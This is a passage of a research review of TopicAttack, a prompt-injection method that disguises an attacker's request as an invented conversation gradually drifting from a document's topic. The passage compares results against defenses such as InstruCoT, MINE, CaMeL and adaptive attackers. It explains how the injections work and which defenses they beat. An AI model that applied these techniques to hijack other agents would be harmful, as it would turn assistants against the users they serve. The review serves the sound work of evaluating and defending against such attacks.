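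Of the six attacks, TopicAttack had the highest ratio with no defense, with StruQ and with SecAlign, and attacks with higher ratios generally succeeded more often. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports a similar shift in selected parts of a defended model, which moved from the user's prompt toward the attack as an optimized injection improved. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, used attention patterns to find and delete injected text, and their detector outperformed 15 other defenses.

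Attention is a useful sign of an injection. Chen and colleagues go further in their conclusion and call the shift in attention "the underlying reason" for TopicAttack's success, but their data don't establish that. The six attacks differ in length, wording and markers, any of which could raise both the attention ratio and the success rate. Chen and colleagues also don't specify when they measured attention. If their averages include attention during the reply, the cause could even run the other way, since a model that has begun writing a coffee advertisement will attend to the request for one.

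To show that attention helps cause an attack's success, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the model's behavior changes. *IterInject* (Zixuan Chen, Jiaxiang Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this on one model, using injections other than TopicAttack's. Blocking attention to the injected text in the model's middle-to-late layers reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, so attention was part of the cause there, but most of the attacks still worked.

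Other experiments also give reason for caution about interpreting attention. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that a model attended to the text wrapped around harmful requests just as strongly when it refused as when it complied. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted a false name in a model's internal state. The components that normally copy names still attended to the true name in the text but passed on the false one.

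*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for a different internal signal, the one that separates instructions from data. The signal was readable in earlier layers of a Qwen model, but changing it there never altered which tool the model chose. The same change a few layers later altered 82 to 98 percent of the choices.

Chen and colleagues didn't try such interventions on TopicAttack. A simpler check would be to measure the attention ratio on Llama3-8B with SecAlign, where the attack almost always fails. If the ratio is high there too, drawing the model's attention is not enough to make it follow the injected instruction.

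## Tests by other researchers, 2026

Three independent groups tested TopicAttack in 2026. Two used it to evaluate new defenses. Both confirmed that it works very well on undefended models, but they also found defenses that stop most of the attacks. The third group compared it with other attacks on agents that carry out whole tasks, where it did much worse than the original results would suggest.

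### Training a model to judge each instruction

Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy*, introduced InstruCoT, a defense that trains a model to list the instructions in its input and judge each one before answering. They compared it with existing defenses on two Llama and two Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured the defense rate, which is the percentage of cases in which the model resists the injection. The figures below are averages over the four models for 208 cases with injections in outside content.

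| Defense | TopicAttack | Average for nine older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| ISE | 21.4 | 76.3 |
| PromptArmor | 67.3 | 50.1 |
| Meta SecAlign | 71.0 | 86.5 |
| InstruCoT's training without the reasoning | 15.1 | 63.5 |
| InstruCoT | 87.7 | 94.0 |

The nine older attacks are the five from the original paper, plus versions of four of them that put an injection at both the beginning and the end of the text. Some of these beat TopicAttack when there was no defense. For example, fake completion at both ends left a defense rate of only 2.4 percent. TopicAttack had the advantage against models with defensive training. It was the most successful of the ten attacks against ISE and Meta SecAlign, and tied for most successful against InstruCoT.

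Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a learned signal to every token that marks it as part of the system prompt, the user's message, outside data or the model's own output. Training teaches the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message and the user's message over outside data. Chang and colleagues think ISE fails against TopicAttack because the attack blurs the boundary between the injection and the surrounding text, so the model fails to identify which region has priority.

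That can't be the whole explanation, because the application sets the marks, so every token of the invented conversation still carries the mark for data, however smooth the transition. The model probably gives more weight to what the text looks like than to the mark, as Ye and colleagues found with role tags. ISE's next-worst result, 53.5 percent, was against fake completion at both ends, which also imitates chat turns. But ISE resisted the Combined attack 82.0 percent of the time, even though that attack also contains an invented answer.

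PromptArmor uses GPT-4 to find anything in the incoming text that looks like an injection, then deletes it before the main model sees the text. PromptArmor worked better against TopicAttack than against Naive (41.4 percent) or Ignore (30.3 percent). A long chat transcript in the middle of a document is probably easier for a separate model to notice than a single stray request.

Meta SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign. It gives outside content its own input role, and its training examples have injections at random positions. On Llama3.1-8B, it resisted TopicAttack in 70.6 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent for SecAlign on the same model in the original tests. The test cases differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that SecAlign failed almost completely in the original tests partly because of the narrow training Yulin Chen and colleagues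 gave it.

InstruCoT's training set has 74,810 examples, and a little over half contain an injected instruction. Some of these instructions are close to the application's purpose and others are unrelated, so an abrupt change of subject is not a reliable sign of an injection. For each example, GPT-4.1 wrote a three-part analysis that lists every instruction in the input, whether each one conflicts with the system prompt, and which ones the model should follow. The model learns to write this analysis before its answer.

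The analysis accounted for nearly all of the improvement against TopicAttack. When Chang and colleagues trained the models on the same data without it, the defense rate was 15.1 percent, hardly better than with no defense, so varied examples alone were not enough. One plausible reason is that listing the instructions separates the attacker's request from the conversation that leads up to it. "Write an advertisement for Starbucks" looks natural after a chat about Starbucks branches, but out of place in a list next to the system prompt of an application that answers geography questions.

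InstruCoT may work less well for a general assistant, whose system prompt rules out very little. The analysis also takes extra time. Every attack in these tests was fixed in advance, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker revised the injection after seeing it fail.

### What happens to the user's question

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested TopicAttack, which it calls "conv_attack", on 694 of the 900 Inj-SQuAD cases. One of the three models tested, Llama-3.1-70B, also appears in the original paper, so its results can be compared directly. All results are percentages.

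| Defense | ASR, original paper | ASR, Phan and colleagues | Correct answers to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.22 | 97.84 | 0.43 |
| Spotlighting | 97.22 | 96.83 | 0.58 |
| Sandwich | 81.00 | 79.68 | 21.33 |
| INDIRECT-PIA | not tested | 0.00 | 4.03 |
| MINE | not tested | 0.14 | 92.22 |

The success rates agree to within 1.4 percentage points, but Phan and colleagues may have reused the published injections. They write only that their attacks come from existing benchmarks or are simple adaptations of them. If they did reuse the injections, they have confirmed that those texts work, but not that someone else following the method would produce equally good ones.

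The last column shows whether an attack replaces the correct answer or only adds to it, which the original scoring did not show. Without an injection, the model answered 92.51 percent of the questions correctly. The Naive attack reduced this to 70.32 percent and TopicAttack to 0.43 percent, so TopicAttack almost always replaces the answer. With Sandwich, TopicAttack's success rate was 79.68 percent and accuracy was 21.33 percent, so at least 58 percent of replies contained the attacker's text and no correct answer.

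If an attack replaces the answer, a person who asks for the area of Jacksonville and gets a coffee advertisement will probably notice, but nobody is there to notice when an agent works unattended.

Fake completion beat TopicAttack on Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three models. Without a defense, fake completion scored 94.52 percent and TopicAttack 87.90 percent; with Sandwich, they scored 73.92 and 40.49 percent. Perhaps the gradual lead-in has less effect on a model this small, though Phan and colleagues don't investigate this.

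INDIRECT-PIA, from the same 2025 paper as the Inj-SQuAD dataset, is a trained detector that finds and removes injected text. It stopped every attack in these tests, but after it filtered out TopicAttack, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 4.03 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74.64 to 89.48 percent for the older attacks. The detector apparently removes the passage containing the answer along with the injection, probably because the injection begins by discussing the same subject as the document.

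### Why a relevance filter catches an attack that starts on topic

MINE doesn't look for attacks. It keeps the passages that are most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest before the model reads anything. The filter first splits the document into passages of one or more sentences, each at least 50 characters long. It turns the question and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and then looks for the set of passages C with the highest score:

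score(C) = −½ log(1 − s²) − α × Var(C)

Here, s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, so the first term grows as the set becomes more relevant. Var(C) is the average squared distance of the passages from their average, so the second term penalizes a set that contains an outlier. The constant α is 0.4. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method gives each passage a weight, adjusts the weights in 20 steps to raise the score, and keeps the five passages with the highest weights.

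TopicAttack begins on the document's topic, but the filter scores short passages rather than the injection as a whole. An early exchange about the size of Jacksonville may well pass, but it is harmless by itself. The instruction to write a Starbucks advertisement has little to do with the area of a city, so it would probably score low. Even if the instruction survived, MINE reorders the passages by relevance, which would break up the gradual sequence.

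Both parts of the score matter. On Llama-3.1-70B, a simpler filter that ranked passages only by similarity to the question let through 7.64 percent of attacks, averaged over five attack types, compared with 0.55 percent for MINE.

Phan and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how a particular defended system behaves. Their attacker knows MINE's algorithm and settings and writes injections that are hard to separate from relevant text. The attack success rate against MINE rose to 4.76 percent on the usual short documents and 23.20 percent on documents averaging about 4,000 words, where accuracy fell to 65.13 percent. MINE still had the highest accuracy of the defenses they compared, but it is a serious problem that almost a quarter of attacks succeeded on long documents.

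The method also suits factual questions better than summaries of a whole document. A factual question can often be answered from one sentence, so discarding most of the document does little harm, but summarizing requires much of the text that the filter would remove.

### Whole tasks with working tools

The least favorable evidence for TopicAttack comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses working tools to carry out whole tasks, and the data it reads contains injections. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic attacker to this benchmark. A language model writes an injection, receives only the number of times it succeeded, and tries to improve it over six rounds.

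AutoDojo compared its attacker with four earlier ones, including TopicAttack, on 389 cases involving banking, Slack messages and travel, using GPT-4o-mini with no defense as the agent. TopicAttack succeeded in at most 23.1 percent of cases, which was the rate for the best of the four earlier attacks. AutoDojo's attacker succeeded in 52.4 percent, and a fixed template supplied with AgentDojo, a blunt command posing as an urgent message from the user, succeeded in 58.6 percent.

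On InjecAgent, TopicAttack had succeeded 97.06 percent of the time against the same model. Part of the gap arises because InjecAgent tests only the next tool call after a prepared result, while in AgentDojo the agent has to find the injected text on its own and then complete the attacker's task, for instance by sending a payment to the right account. GPT-4o-mini completed only 66.7 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no attack present, so it would presumably fail some of the attacker's tasks as well.

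But neither a harder benchmark nor the small number of attempts allowed for each attack explains why a crude template did so much better on the same cases. TopicAttack as published needs no feedback from its target. Ma and colleagues tested it in that form and with a feedback loop the same size as AutoDojo's, then used the better result. The limit on attempts is more likely to have hurt two of the other attacks, which train an attacking model by trial and error and improved against nearly every defense when given their full training budgets.

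The template may suit an undefended agent. It claims the user's authority outright and tells the agent to do the attacker's task first, while TopicAttack surrounds its request with a conversation designed for a model that would resist an abrupt request. Against PIGuard, a classifier that deletes suspicious sentences, the template never succeeded, and the best of the four earlier attacks succeeded 18.1 percent of the time. Against DataFilter, a language model trained to remove injected text, the template did better, succeeding 12.6 percent of the time compared with 5.7 percent for the best earlier attack.

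AutoDojo's attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard to 28.0 percent, which shows that tests with fixed attacks can be misleading. *PISmith* (2026) reports a similar result for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against it, but an attacking model trained against it succeeded on 87 percent of first attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. Meta SecAlign's 71.0 percent defense rate against TopicAttack therefore applies to the attack as published, and a determined attacker could probably succeed more often.

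### Restricting where tool arguments come from

Two of the defenses Ma and colleagues tested don't depend on how an injection is worded. CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the origin of every argument against a set of security rules. ROPE also tracks the origin of sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content rather than the user.

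In TopicAttack's smart-lock example, the stranger's identity would come from the injected document. Even if the conversation led the model to treat access as approved by the user, the check would still block the call, because it tests only where the identity came from. This protection depends on correct rules.

On GPT-4o-mini, neither the fixed template nor AutoDojo's attacker succeeded against CaMeL. Against ROPE, they succeeded in 6.4 and 4.4 percent of cases, respectively. Both defenses reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present, from 66.7 percent without a defense to 59.6 percent with ROPE and 26.3 percent with CaMeL. Some loss is hard to avoid, since a user who says "pay this bill" usually wants the agent to take the account number from the bill. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE, so a test of ROPE by an outside group would be useful.

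These checks apply only to tool calls, so they would do little about TopicAttack's attacks on chatbots.

Attackers can also leave the user's task in place and corrupt its details. In an example from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a buyer in a refund dispute submits evidence claiming $1,074.99 when the order record authorizes $899.99. The agent uses the expected tool to do what the user asked, but pays the wrong amount. Across 90 such cases, a defense that restricts which tools an agent may call lowered the attack success rate only from 17.0 to 15.4 percent. A relevance filter like MINE would probably work poorly too, because the false claim is highly relevant to the task.

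### Frontier models in late 2026

Newer models than those in the TopicAttack tests resist injections much better. In Ma and colleagues' tests without a defense, the fixed template succeeded 58.6 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 6.9 percent on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. AutoDojo's attacker succeeded 8.7 percent of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues compared TopicAttack with the other attacks only on GPT-4o-mini, so its success rate on the newer models is unknown.

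In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied stronger models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they write that fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. That date seems slightly too early, since TopicAttack, a fixed attack, usually succeeded against GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. By the fall of 2026, though, even attacks written by people in a large public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time when researchers reused them on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

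Automated attackers that adapt still succeed. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an attacker has up to 320 attempts to make a model call a harmless but unrelated tool. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models they tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in one. Because a single success counts against the model, this measure is much harsher than TopicAttack's single-attempt rates. The researchers switched off the separate defenses that normally surround Gemini, and they tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

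The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. With a limit of 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from a smaller Gemini model in every scenario, but resisted attacks from another copy of itself in only 87 scenarios. A model that looks safe today may therefore become easier to attack as better attacking models appear.

Zscaler found websites where real attackers used indirect prompt injection. The 2026 studies tested TopicAttack only on benchmarks, not on applications in public use, so they can't show whether any attackers use it.
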